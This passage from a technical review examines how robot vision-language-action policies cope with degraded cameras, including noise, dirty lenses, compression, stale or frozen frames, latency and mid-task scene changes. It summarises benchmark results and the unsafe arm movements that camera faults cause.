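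Darkness alone did less damage. When a program cut the brightness to 28% and added noise, π0.5 still succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. When the team dimmed the actual room and added noise to both camera streams, π0.5 failed in all 40 trials, and the arm hardly approached the objects. The average pixel value on the scene camera fell from about 128 to between 15 and 19, so the camera had not compensated for the dim light as the cameras in Cowling's experiment did. With repair, π0.5 succeeded in 33 of 40 trials.

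### Where the damage enters the network

Fu and colleagues compared the features of clean and corrupted images at successive stages of the network and found that much of the degradation appeared at the projector, which sits between the vision encoder and the language model. They also sorted the projector's output into two groups for an example scene from LIBERO-Object. With VLA-Adapter's ordinary projector, the groups mixed the objects with the background, and noise made the mixing worse.

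Their replacement, used in a policy called StableVLA, keeps the ordinary projector and adds a second path beside it. Let $X$ hold the image features, with one row per patch and one column per channel (a single number in each patch's vector). The new path works in three steps:

1. It measures how strongly each pair of channels varies together across the patches, as $Q^\top K$. Here $K$ is $X$ itself and $Q$ is a learned transformation of it.
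2. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each result into a gate between 0 and 1, with a learned scale $\tau$.
3. The gates control how a processed copy of the features, $V$, passes through, and the module adds the result to the ordinary projector's output:

$$A = \sigma(\tau\,Q^\top K), \qquad Z = \mathrm{MLP}(X) + \tanh(\lambda)\,V A$$

Fu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3, which gives the new path a weight of about 0.29. They reason that random noise varies independently of the channels that describe objects, so the gates for noisy channels should close. The module's formula doesn't guarantee this, because two unrelated channels give a gate of 0.5. The derivation includes a learned threshold that could close the gate, but the formula omits it.

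Fu and colleagues report that in simulation on LIBERO, the module raised average success across all corruption types and the three levels from 58.5% for VLA-Adapter to 79.1% for StableVLA, with no corrupted images in training. The new path adds fewer than 10 million parameters. Average success was 76.0% without the ordinary projector beside it, and 62.8% with softmax gates, which make channels compete with one another.

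This is good evidence that a different projector can help, but weaker evidence that the projector is the main cause of the problem. The LIBERO tests compared StableVLA, with some training settings tuned for each suite, against VLA-Adapter's released weights, so part of the gain may come from training. In the same tests, OpenVLA-OFT averaged about 73% and π0.5 about 76% without the new module, so larger models with broader training can evidently reach similar robustness without it.

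### Hidden objects and dirty lenses

A cereal box in front of a cup and a smear on the lens can hide the same pixels. Moving the camera sideways can reveal what is behind the box, but the smear moves with the camera and keeps covering the same part of the image. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues point out that active perception, in which a robot moves its camera to get a better view, therefore can't solve the problem of a smear on the lens. A second camera can help in both cases.

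A wrist camera may see past the box because the hand moves during the task. But a policy trained by imitation is unlikely to move the camera just to see around an obstacle unless its demonstrators did.

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues simulated several faults that stay in the same place in the image. They covered the centre with a black square, drew black lines at random heights, or added blurred, half-transparent circles to imitate water drops. The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO-Long and Meta-World, another collection of simulated tasks.

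| Fault | π0.5, LIBERO-Long | SmolVLA, LIBERO-Long | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 43 | 58 |
| Water drops | 68 | 11 | 40 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 | 16 | 33 |
| Lines over 20% of the image | 62 | 1 | 20 |
| Lines over 50% of the image | 2 | 0 | 21 |

The square hides the part of the image where the task usually takes place, yet π0.5 performed far better with it than with the denser lines. One likely reason is that the square leaves many image patches untouched, while the lines cross nearly all of them and add strong false edges. The team lists dead pixels as another sensor fault but did not test them.

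A fingerprint or droplet on a lens usually appears as a soft haze over part of the picture, not a black square, because a camera focused on the table can't also focus on its own lens. To test such effects, Fu and colleagues put oil or a plastic cover on the camera lens of a two-armed Astribot S1 robot. They also added digital noise (levels 2 to 4) and defocus blur (levels 3 to 5). They report each policy's loss from its clean score, and the table converts these losses into average success over four tasks, in percent.

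| Condition | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 57.5 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Oil on the lens | 35.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Plastic cover | 20.0 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| Defocus blur | 23.3 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 7.6 | 33.3 | 20.9 |

The paper ranks the policies by how many points they lost on average, and StableVLA lost the fewest in every condition. But π0.5 started with a much higher success rate and still completed more tasks in every condition except noise. The oil and plastic results come from 40 trials per policy, which is too few to separate StableVLA from π0.5 but enough to show that a dirty lens is a serious problem for VLA-Adapter.

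Under noise, π0.5 lost about 62 points on the real robot, although it handled noise at levels 3 and 4 well in simulation. The real tasks, cameras and training data all differed from those in simulation, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### Video compression and lost packets

JPEG compresses each image separately. Video codecs such as H.264 save more space by storing a complete key frame occasionally and, in between, mainly the changes from earlier frames. At a low bitrate, fine texture disappears and moving edges become blocky.

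Fang and colleagues re-encoded their robot recordings with x264, a common H.264 encoder, at four bitrates. They measured image quality as the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the original and decoded pixel values. A higher number means a closer match. Quality fell from 44.8 dB at 1,000 kilobits per second to 42.1 dB at 300, 38.0 dB at 100 and 33.1 dB at 50. Even the lowest value corresponds to a typical error of only about 6 brightness steps out of 255.

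The JPEG images in the joint-angle test had a PSNR of 36.0 dB and shifted the prediction by only 0.32°, about half the sampling spread. Video at 100 kilobits per second or more may therefore be fairly harmless for this policy, but this is an inference, because the team reports no predicted movements or success rates for the re-encoded video. PSNR is also a poor guide to how much a policy's output will change. Haze had a worse PSNR than motion blur (20.3 dB against 24.4 dB) but shifted the predicted joint angles by a tenth as much.

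*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes simulated video-compression noise and dirty lenses among the perturbations it uses to train and test policies. Simulating compression on intact frames does not show what happens when part of a video stream is lost.

When a network loses a packet, the decoder may fill the gap with old or incorrect image content. Later frames build on that content, so the damage can spread and last until the next key frame. Fang and colleagues tested compression without packet loss, but they placed key frames 30 frames apart in 20-frame-per-second video, so one lost packet could spoil up to 1.5 seconds of images. The black lines that Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues drew imitate a transmission fault more closely, but don't reproduce the spread from frame to frame. A direct test would send both camera streams through a network that drops packets while the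 arm works and compare task success at different loss rates.

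## Frozen, late and dropped images, and changes during a task

The age of an image matters as well as its quality. Suppose a robot carries out 20 actions a second and its policy takes new images after every eight actions. The arm then moves for 0.4 seconds without a new image, and a hand travelling at 0.2 m/s covers 8 cm in that time. This does little harm if nothing else in the room moves, because the policy planned the movement from a correct picture. But if someone nudges the cup the robot is reaching for just after the camera takes the picture, the hand keeps moving towards the cup's old position.

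Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, measure this as staleness, the average time between the capture of an image and the execution of an action based on it. With a query interval of $E$ actions and a computing delay of $L$ action steps, the average is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{E-1}{2} + L$$

steps. For the robot above, that is 3.5 steps, or 0.175 seconds, if computing takes no time. A computing delay of 100 milliseconds adds two steps and raises it to 0.275 seconds. Any time the image spends in the camera or on the network comes on top.

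In this formula, a step of delay counts twice as much as a step of query interval. An experiment in *RAVEL* (2026) fits that ratio well. It tested DynamicVLA, a policy trained to handle moving objects, in 450 simulated episodes per setting. When the images were eight steps old instead of two, success fell from 46.9% to 31.1%, a loss of 15.8 points. When the vision-language part of the network updated every eight steps instead of every two, success fell from 46.9% to 38.2%, a loss of 8.7 points.

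### Four timing problems

| Problem | What the policy receives | Age of the newest image |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped frame | One image goes missing and the next arrives normally | Rises briefly, then recovers |
| Constant delay | Every image arrives late by the same amount | Stays too high by a fixed amount |
| Frozen stream | One old image, again and again | Grows until the stream restarts |
| Lasting change during the task | Current images of a changed scene or from a changed view | Normal, but actions already in the queue predate the change |

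Of these faults, a single dropped frame usually matters least. A camera running at 30 images a second delivers 12 images during the 0.4 seconds between predictions, and the policy uses only one of them. A dropped frame has an effect only if it is the one the policy needs. The policy then uses the previous image, which is 33 milliseconds older, and a hand moving at 0.2 m/s travels about 7 mm in that time. After a two-second freeze, the same hand could be 40 cm from where the image shows it, and the arm may push into things the frozen image doesn't show.

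### Frame drops on a small robot computer

In *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget*, Singh, Samuel and colleagues (2026) counted dropped frames on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Super, an entry-level computer for robots. Three USB cameras each delivered 10 images a second at 640 by 480 pixels. The team compared ordinary capture software with a version that keeps images in memory the graphics processor can read directly. Neither version dropped any frames in its five runs of 1,800 frames each.

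Reading a frame took about 99 milliseconds on average with either version of the software, nearly all of it spent waiting for the camera to produce the next image. The slowest reads averaged 117 milliseconds with the ordinary software and 102 with the alternative. Processor load differed more. The busiest core peaked at 98% with the ordinary software and 77% with the alternative. A saturated core can make a robot miss its control deadlines even when every frame arrives.

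This is reassuring for short runs with wired cameras, but each run lasted only about a minute, so a camera that stalls once an hour would probably have passed. The capture program used about 75 MB of memory, too little to include the team's policy, so the cameras may not have been competing with the policy for the processor. The test also did not cover Wi-Fi.

When frames arrive faster than a program can read them, capture software can either drop frames or deliver them late. If it queues every frame, the program falls further behind the live scene. Singh and colleagues set their alternative software to discard old frames when new ones arrive, which is normally better for control.

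Their robot also shows that a policy can sometimes succeed with infrequent images. It ran ACT, the small policy from earlier comparisons, and executed all 100 predicted actions at 10 actions a second before taking new images. Although it moved for 10 seconds at a time without a new image, it picked up a beanbag with two arms and put it in the target zone in 19 of 20 trials. Nothing moved the beanbag during a trial, and a soft bag tolerates an imprecise grip.

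### Delay from the policy's own computing

Even with a perfect camera, the policy needs time to predict actions. *RTPolicy* (Hou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) ran one compact policy on two robot computers and measured 30 milliseconds per prediction on one and 150 on the other. The arm can either stop and wait for each prediction (synchronous execution) or continue with the previous chunk of actions while the computer prepares the next one (asynchronous execution).

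Wen and colleagues tested both on four LIBERO tasks with slowly moving targets, using 200 runs per condition. With synchronous execution and a target speed of 0.1 m/s, a 100-millisecond delay cut π0.5's success at setting a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success at grasping a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets were almost still, even a 200-millisecond delay lowered success by only a few percentage points. Standard LIBERO therefore shows little of the effect of delay, because its objects stay still until the robot moves them.

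During a 200-millisecond delay, the plate moves 2 cm, and the bowl has to land in a zone only 3 cm wide. The delay also makes the arm pause. In a task where the arm drops a package into a moving basket, these pauses slow it by 34% on average, so it struggles to keep up. The basket's opening tolerates errors across 12 cm, so the pauses are the main problem in that task. With a 200-millisecond delay, asynchronous execution raised π0.5's success there from 48.5% to 81.5%. GR00T N1.7 improved only from 30.0% to 32.0%, but it was already sensitive to where the basket started and succeeded in just 52% of runs with an almost still basket and no delay.

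Asynchronous execution works only if the robot skips actions whose time has passed. If a prediction takes four steps, its first four actions describe movement that should already have happened. *DynamicVLA* (2026) shows the limit of this method. Its policy takes about six steps to predict 20 actions, which leaves 14 usable. With four extra steps of delay, a prediction takes about 10 steps and leaves 10 usable actions, just enough to last until the next prediction is ready. Success held steady under moderate extra delay and fell once the robot ran out of actions and had to wait.

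### When the image is already old

Lyu and colleagues measured how much old observations hurt performance when the robot doesn't skip any actions. At every prediction, the policies received images and joint readings that were 0.25 seconds old. The success rates of unmodified policies fell by 15 to 48 percentage points. With HOMEWARD's view correction, they fell by 38 to 70 points, partly because they started higher. On the long tasks, for example, π0's success rate fell from 44.9% to 13.4% without correction and from 78.3% to 26.5% with it.

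The damage came from the robot's own movement, since the objects in these tasks didn't move on their own. Suppose the image shows the hand 5 cm short of a cup, but the hand has moved those 5 cm since the image was taken. The policy commands another 5 cm, and the hand overshoots. Holding the arm still for the same 0.25 seconds at each prediction had done little harm, because the arm stayed where the image showed it.

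The scene camera had also moved in this test, and the joint readings were as late as the images, so the losses don't measure the effect of late images alone. In the benchmark *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), one camera stays current while the other gives delayed images (with three lengths of delay), a frozen image or a replay of earlier images. The table gives average success over these five settings, in percent.

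| Policy | Both cameras current | Scene camera stale | Wrist camera stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 37.2 | 10.9 |
| π0 | 92.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 21.4 | 19.7 |
| FastWAM | 98.8 | 21.7 | 12.4 |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0 | 55.8 | 13.3 |
| LaWAM | 98.5 | 10.0 | 23.3 |

A stale wrist image hurt performance more than a stale scene image in five of the six policies, probably because the wrist view changes fastest as the hand nears an object. The exception was LaWAM, a world-action model, which relied more on the scene camera. OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 did worse with a stale scene view than with none. They succeeded in 21% to 37% of runs when the view was stale and in 43% to 49% when the benchmark removed it. These averages combine different lengths of delay, so they don't show how old an image has to be before the robot would do better without it.

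The same benchmark includes a test on a real Franka arm, with ten trials per condition, in which images from the scene camera arrive one prediction cycle late. With the delay, π0.5 fell from ten successes to two on a pick-and-place task, but it succeeded every time, with or without the delay, on a simpler task of moving a box from one side to the other. The effect of a delay can therefore depend on the task, even with the same robot and policy. LaWAM fell from eight successes to three on the first task and from eight to four on the second.

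Training on altered images is unlikely to solve timing problems. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the robot's control loop at rates from 5 to 100 actions a second instead of the 20 used in training. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 66.1% success, down from 96.6%. The version that Fei and colleagues had retrained on altered scenes did no better, averaging 65.3%.

### Real-time chunking

Asynchronous execution can also cause problems when the robot switches from one chunk of actions to the next. The old chunk may take the arm to the left of an obstacle and the new one to the right. Switching halfway makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two plans can steer it into the obstacle. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, introduced real-time chunking to prevent this without retraining the policy. The method keeps the actions the robot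 is already committed to and generates the rest of the new chunk to match them.

Let $H$ be the number of actions in a chunk, $E$ the query interval and $d$ the number of steps the computer needs for a prediction. The robot will certainly execute the next $d$ actions of the old chunk before the new one is ready, so the method holds those fixed. It then gives each position $i$ in the new chunk a weight that sets how closely the new action should follow the old one:

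$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-E \\ 0 & i \ge H-E \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-E-i}{H-E-d+1}$$

With $H = 16$, $E = 5$ and $d = 4$, the first four actions have weight 1. The next seven overlap with the old chunk but can still change, and their weights fall from 0.71 to 0.01. The last five lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so it does not constrain them.

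The method applies the weights while the flow-matching head turns random numbers into a movement. At every step, it estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old chunk and pushes it towards the old actions in proportion to their weights. A real two-armed robot controlled by π0.5 made the same movement 20% faster this way than when it stopped for each prediction. It could light a match even with delays of more than 300 milliseconds.

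### What real-time chunking can't recover

Real-time chunking assumes that the image is current when the prediction begins. Black and colleagues say so in a footnote, and *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) explicitly excludes the delay in obtaining an image from its definition. If the image arrives five steps late and the prediction takes four more, the new chunk starts nine steps in the past, but the method accounts for only four.

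If the extra delay is constant and known, engineers could in principle add it to the calculation and skip nine actions, which would leave seven in a chunk of 16. This can't work for a frozen stream, because the image keeps getting older. After 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds at 20 actions a second, every action predicted from the last good image lies in the past. Real-time chunking would still join each new chunk smoothly to the last, so the movement could look normal while the policy worked from an old image, and detecting the freeze requires a separate check.

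*FASTER* (2026) criticises real-time methods for focusing on smooth transitions and neglecting how quickly the robot responds to something new. In *StreamingVLA* (2026), the robot takes its next image before finishing its current actions. This saves time, but the image is older when the new actions begin. Doing this at every opportunity cut average success from 97.1% to 86.2%, and the paper reports that real-time chunking could not make up for the missing information. Taking early images only when they were judged safe kept success at 94.7%.

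Training can help a policy allow for its own movement since the last image. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) tested UniVLA on LIBERO-Long with old vision-language features, and success fell from 92.0% to 85.2%. Training with such delays raised success to 89.0%, and adding the policy's recent actions as input raised it to 91.2%. The recent actions help the policy work out where its arm has moved since the image, but not whether someone has moved an object.

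### LIBERO-MAX: a change halfway through

Sometimes viewing conditions change during a task even when the images are current. For example, someone bumps the camera while the robot's hand is moving toward a bowl, or the lens gets dirty. Most benchmarks set such conditions before the first action, so they can't show how a policy copes when it based its earlier movements on images taken under different conditions.

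*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 8,000 pairs of simulated trials. The first trial in each pair runs without a new event, and every action is recorded. The second starts from the same state and replays those actions until the robot's hand first comes near the relevant object. Then one thing changes for the rest of the trial, and the policy has to continue. Because the two trials are identical up to that moment, a worse start can't explain a difference in outcome.

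There are eight kinds of event, with 1,000 pairs each:

- The target object moves.
- The place where it has to go moves.
- The scene camera shifts, turns and changes its field of view.
- The lighting becomes brighter or dimmer.
- Noise appears in the image and something blocks part of it.
- The image's colours change.
- Five irrelevant objects appear.
- An obstacle appears in the hand's path.

The starting scenes come from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO. Many are already difficult before the event, so success without an event is well below the usual LIBERO scores. All 14 policies that Zhang and colleagues ran did worse after the event, by 11.0 to 25.7 points. Between 20.8% and 56.1% of the trials that had succeeded without an event failed with one.

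The table shows nine of the policies. Success is in percent, and the last three columns give the change in percentage points for a single kind of event.

| Policy | No event | With event | Former successes lost | Camera shift | Light | Noise and blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3 | 66.9 | 20.8 | −17.9 | +0.6 | −20.6 |
| π0.5 | 79.7 | 65.7 | 21.6 | −23.9 | +0.2 | −22.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 73.0 | 57.7 | 26.6 | +0.9 | +0.1 | −27.5 |
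| GR00T N1.7 | 69.3 | 50.0 | 33.7 | −31.8 | +0.3 | −17.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 64.3 | 43.2 | 37.1 | −35.6 | −1.2 | −28.3 |
| DiT4DiT | 65.1 | 39.4 | 42.3 | −31.5 | −7.6 | −67.9 |
| X-VLA | 62.6 | 37.7 | 43.3 | −55.9 | +0.7 | −30.0 |
| Fast-WAM | 42.0 | 24.0 | 49.8 | −28.1 | −3.6 | −43.1 |
| SmolVLA | 26.1 | 15.0 | 56.1 | −14.7 | −2.3 | −18.5 |

SmolVLA lost the fewest points overall but the largest share of its successes, because it had so few to begin with. The light event barely affected most policies, but it only scales the scene's lighting, so it doesn't test coloured spotlights or glare. The noise event reduced every policy's success rate by at least 17 points and cut Fast-WAM's from 43.4% to 0.3%. This event also blocks part of the view, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the blocked view. Cleaning up the images before they reached X-VLA recovered some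 of the loss.

Moving the target was the most harmful event for 11 of the 14 policies. Automated checks confirmed that the altered scenes were physically valid, but nobody has shown that every task remains possible after its event. Some failures after a moved object or a new obstacle may therefore have occurred because the task had become impossible. In 3% to 12% of trials, depending on the policy, either the event never happened or the policy received no new image after it. The results still include those trials, which makes the measured losses smaller.

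### Starting in the changed view

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a camera shift does more harm during a task than before it starts. They ran three policies on all 1,000 camera cases with the camera in its original position, with it moved before the start, and with it moved halfway through. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Original camera | Moved from the start | Moved midway |
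|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| π0.5 | 79.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 |

All three policies did better when the camera moved midway through the task than when it moved before the start. By midway the hand was already close to the object, so the policy had less left to do from the unfamiliar view. In 106 cases, X-VLA succeeded both with the original camera and after a midway move but failed when the camera had moved from the start. In 74 of those cases, the hand never came within 18 cm of the object during the failed run. So a test that moves the camera before the first action, as LIBERO-Plus does, doesn't obviously underestimate the harm from a camera bumped during a task.

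The pattern was the same with a move a quarter as strong. X-VLA succeeded in 36.0% of trials when the move was there from the start and 51.7% when it came midway. HiMem-WAM's average barely changed, but the midway move turned 66 successes into failures and 67 failures into successes.

### Looking more often

After an event, the robot first finishes the actions already in its queue. Six policies with detailed logs averaged 2.0 to 7.5 such actions before the next image, or roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at 20 actions a second. Querying the policy more often would shorten this delay, so Zhang and colleagues tried 18 combinations of policy and query interval on 800 of the pairs. In every combination, success was 11.1 to 23.0 points lower with an event than without one.

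Policies sometimes did worse when they took new images more often. X-VLA succeeded in 10.8% of trials with an event when it took new images after every two actions, and in 39.2% when it took them after every 16. π0.5 also did better with longer intervals, up to its setup's limit of eight actions. This may be partly because each new prediction gives the policy a chance to switch to a different plan. But for X-VLA and GR00T N1.7, the length of the predicted chunk changed along with the interval, so those results don't isolate the effect of taking images more often.

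More frequent images did help Wen and colleagues' robot with the moving plate. At a target speed of 0.125 m/s and a computing delay of 50 milliseconds, predicting as often as possible raised π0.5's success rate from 51.5% to 70.0%. Each new image in that task showed a familiar scene with the plate slightly further along, whereas after a camera shift or a burst of noise, each new image is as unfamiliar as the one before.

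Actions queued before the change can't explain every failure either. In the camera test, Zhang and colleagues found 84 cases across the three policies in which the policy succeeded from both the original and the changed view but failed when the view changed midway through the task. In 13 of these cases, the robot executed no previously queued actions after the camera moved.

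## How errors in seeing become unsafe movement

Most robustness tests treat all failures alike. An arm that stops short of a bowl and an arm that sweeps it off the table each count as one failed trial, and success rates don't measure damage done during a trial. To find out whether degraded vision makes a robot dangerous, researchers have to measure what the arm touches, how hard it pushes and what it drops.

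### From a bad image to a collision

A bump that turns a scene camera by 5° can make a cup appear 9 cm from its real position. The error then passes through four stages.

1. The policy places the cup in the wrong spot. This position exists only implicitly in the network's features, so other software on the robot can't easily check it.
2. The action head produces an action chunk that leads to the wrong spot. The movement can be as smooth as a correct one.
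3. The controller, the software that turns commands into motor currents, carries out the chunk. Its job is to make the arm follow the command closely, so a good controller reproduces the error accurately.
4. The hand arrives in the wrong place. It may push over a glass, press into the table, close on nothing or let go of an object above the floor.

The force in the last stage depends on the controller and on the hand's speed. Many controllers act like a spring that pulls the hand from its actual position $x$ towards the commanded position $x_{\text{cmd}}$:

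$$F = K\,(x_{\text{cmd}} - x)$$

With a stiffness $K$ of 1,000 N/m, a command that lies 5 cm below the tabletop presses the hand onto the table with 50 N. Momentum adds to this. If a hand with effective mass $m$ and speed $v$ comes to rest over a distance $s$, the average force is

$$\bar{F} = \frac{m v^2}{2s}$$

A 4 kg mass moving at 0.5 m/s exerts an average force of 25 N on a cushion that gives way by 2 cm, but 500 N on a hard edge that gives way by 1 mm.

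When a chatbot misreads a photograph, a reader can often check the answer before acting on it, but a VLA policy sends its output straight to the motors, even when the image is useless. The arm has usually moved before anyone could review the command, and a better prediction half a second later can't undo damage such as a broken glass.

The harm from a wrong command also depends on the physical situation. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a survey of robot security, points out that the same action can have very different consequences in different physical states. For example, opening the gripper is harmless above a bowl, but not while the robot is carrying a full cup.

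### Black and frozen cameras

*Blackout vs. Freeze* compares the physical effects of two camera faults. Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO, then made one camera fail in simulation while the other kept working. The failed camera either sent only black images (a blackout) or froze on the image from when the fault began. The fault started at the beginning of the trial or shortly after the gripper closed, and lasted until the end of the trial.

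When a camera fault was present from the start, a frozen image reduced success more than a black one, and a fault in the wrist camera reduced it more than the same fault in the scene camera. Across three LIBERO suites of 150 trials each, π0.5 succeeded in 93.1% of trials with normal images. Its success rate fell to 28.9% with the scene camera black, 13.1% with the wrist camera black, 5.8% with the scene camera frozen and 3.6% with the wrist camera frozen. GR00T's results followed the same order, from 98.7% with normal images to zero with the wrist camera frozen.

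Suh and colleagues then measured the arm's behaviour on the Spatial suite in six ways:

- Non-target contact is the share of time steps in which the robot touches something other than the target object or the table.
- Object displacement is the share of trials in which another object stays more than 2 cm from its starting place for at least 0.3 seconds.
- Sustained force is the share of trials in which contact force exceeds 100 N for at least 0.25 seconds.
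- Excess joint speed is the share of trials in which any joint exceeds the manufacturer's speed limit.
- Joint-limit proximity is the share of trials in which either of two chosen joints comes within 5% of the end of its range.
- A drop means that the gripper has lifted the target, loses contact with it, and the target then falls more than 5 cm within 0.1 seconds.

The table gives results for π0.5 as percentages of trials. The first number in each pair is for faults present from the start, and the second is for faults that began after the gripper closed. The team counted drops only for the later faults.

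| Camera fault | Success | Object displacement | Sustained force | Excess joint speed | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 / 95.3 | 2.0 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Scene camera black | 23.3 / 66.0 | 14.0 / 6.7 | 1.3 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7 / 6.7 | 39.3 / 12.7 | 36.7 / 0.7 | 85.3 / 41.3 | 5.3 |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3 / 77.3 | 5.3 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 |
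| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0 / 69.3 | 42.7 / 5.3 | 36.0 / 2.0 | 38.0 / 6.7 | 2.0 |

When the wrist camera failed from the start, π0.5 failed in most trials whether the image was black or frozen, but the arm moved far more dangerously with a frozen image. It displaced another object in 42.7% of trials and applied sustained high force in 36.0%, compared with 5.3% and none with a black image. The arm touched something other than its target in 19.5% of time steps with a frozen image and 1.4% with a black one, which was slightly less than with working cameras.

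Longer trials could explain part of this gap, because measurement stops when the robot succeeds and a failing arm has more time to hit things. But they can't explain most of it, because in the first 105 steps, or about five seconds, the arm had already displaced another object in 23.3% of trials with a frozen wrist image and 2.0% with a black one. The force figures are harder to interpret because they include the robot pressing against itself, and the simulator did not record which two surfaces were in contact.

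The timing of the fault also changes which camera matters. When the wrist image froze after π0.5 had closed its gripper, the policy still succeeded 69.3% of the time, but when the scene image froze at that point, it succeeded only 6.7% of the time. By then the robot has mostly finished using the wrist camera, but it still has to find the place to put the object. In a separate test, Suh and colleagues gave the two cameras images from different moments. π0.5 followed the scene camera in 61.5% of cases while carrying an object, compared with 23.0% early in a trial. The pattern is weaker in GR00T, whose success fell to 26.0% when the wrist image froze after the gripper closed.

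### Why the frozen image does more harm

A frozen image is correct when the fault begins, so the first commands are correct too. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of each hand movement $a$ under a fault with the movement $b$ from a matching trial with normal images, using the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity compares the direction of the commands a policy gives with degraded images to the direction of its normal commands. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. With π0.5's wrist camera frozen, the median was 1.00 during the first second but −0.10 between 2.5 and 4 seconds, by which time the direction of the commands was almost unrelated to normal. With the wrist camera black, the median fell only from 0.99 to 0.74.

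A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy moves the hand towards an object at a speed proportional to the distance it sees, $k$ times that distance. With live images, the remaining distance $d$ shrinks and the hand slows down. With an image frozen at distance $d_0$, the speed never changes:

$$d_{\text{live}}(t) = d_0 e^{-kt}, \qquad d_{\text{frozen}}(t) = d_0(1 - kt)$$

With $d_0 = 20$ cm and $k = 1$ per second, the hand with the frozen image reaches the object after one second without slowing down. Two seconds later, it would be 40 cm past the object if nothing stopped it. A real policy is more complicated, and its joint readings and second camera give it some information about where the arm has gone. But this simple model matches the recorded commands, which look normal for about a second and then go wrong.

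The same persistent push may explain the excess joint speeds. It drives the arm towards the edge of its reach, where even a small hand movement can require a large, fast joint rotation. These speeds take time to appear. When π0.5's wrist image froze after the gripper closed, no joint exceeded its speed limit for the first 2.5 seconds. That would leave a short time for a monitor such as *ActFovea* (2026) to detect the repeated image and stop the arm.

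Suh and colleagues suggest that blackout, where the camera image is entirely black, limits the damage by suppressing movement. This fits the scene-camera results, where the average size of π0.5's movement commands fell from 0.76 to 0.58 in the policy's own units. It doesn't explain the difference between the two wrist-camera faults, because the commands were about equally small under blackout (0.67) and freezing (0.65). The lasting error in direction under freezing is a more likely cause of that difference.

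Blackout also makes the gripper switch between opening and closing, which can release an object in mid-air. π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of trials with a black wrist image and 2.0% with a frozen one, while GR00T dropped it in 6.7% and 4.0%. These small differences could be due to chance, but they were far larger in versions of the policies trained without proprioception.

### Fifty trials on a real arm

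Suh and colleagues repeated the test on a physical robot, using π0.5 to control a small WidowX arm that had to put a black block in a bowl. They trained the policy on 100 demonstrations and ran ten trials under each condition, with each fault present from the start.

The robot succeeded in all ten trials with normal images, nine with the scene camera black and five with it frozen. It failed every trial with either fault in the wrist camera. With normal images, it never dropped the block or touched anything it shouldn't have. With the scene camera black, it touched something else in two of its nine successful trials, which the success rate doesn't reflect. With only nine trials, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 55%.

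These trials support the simulated result that wrist faults are worse for the task. They give less support to the finding about extreme joint movement, because the real arm did not consistently come closer to its joint limits when an image froze. The software between the policy and the motors may be one reason. It limited the size of every step and kept the joints inside their permitted range, so the most extreme commands never reached the arm.

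### Remedies that can restore success and increase contact

Suh and colleagues also tried to make the policies cope with camera faults, first by replacing one camera's image with a black frame in 20% of training samples. The table compares π0.5 before and after this training, with the blackouts applied to the same camera that later failed. Contact and displacement cover the first 105 steps of each trial.

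| Fault from the start | Success (%) | Non-target contact (% of steps) | Object displacement (% of trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black | 23.3 → 95.3 | 5.4 → 2.1 | 5.3 → 2.7 |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7 → 58.7 | 10.1 → 3.9 | 25.3 → 6.0 |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3 → 74.7 | 1.2 → 2.2 | 2.0 → 1.3 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0 → 28.7 | 12.0 → 9.5 | 23.3 → 9.3 |

The training helped even with frozen images, which it had not included. The only figure in the table that got worse was contact when the wrist camera was black, which rose only to about the normal level of 2.5%. An arm that makes little progress touches little, so some extra contact is expected once it starts working again.

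The results were worse for a version of π0.5 without proprioception. With its wrist camera frozen, training raised the share of steps with non-target contact from 5.9% to 10.0%, while success stayed at or near zero.

Protection for one camera did not carry over to the other. After training with scene blackouts, π0.5 succeeded in only 14.3% of trials with the wrist camera black, averaged over two training runs. Training on old images, which resemble a freeze more closely than blackouts do, raised success with a frozen scene image only from zero to 7.3% and left success with a frozen wrist image at zero.

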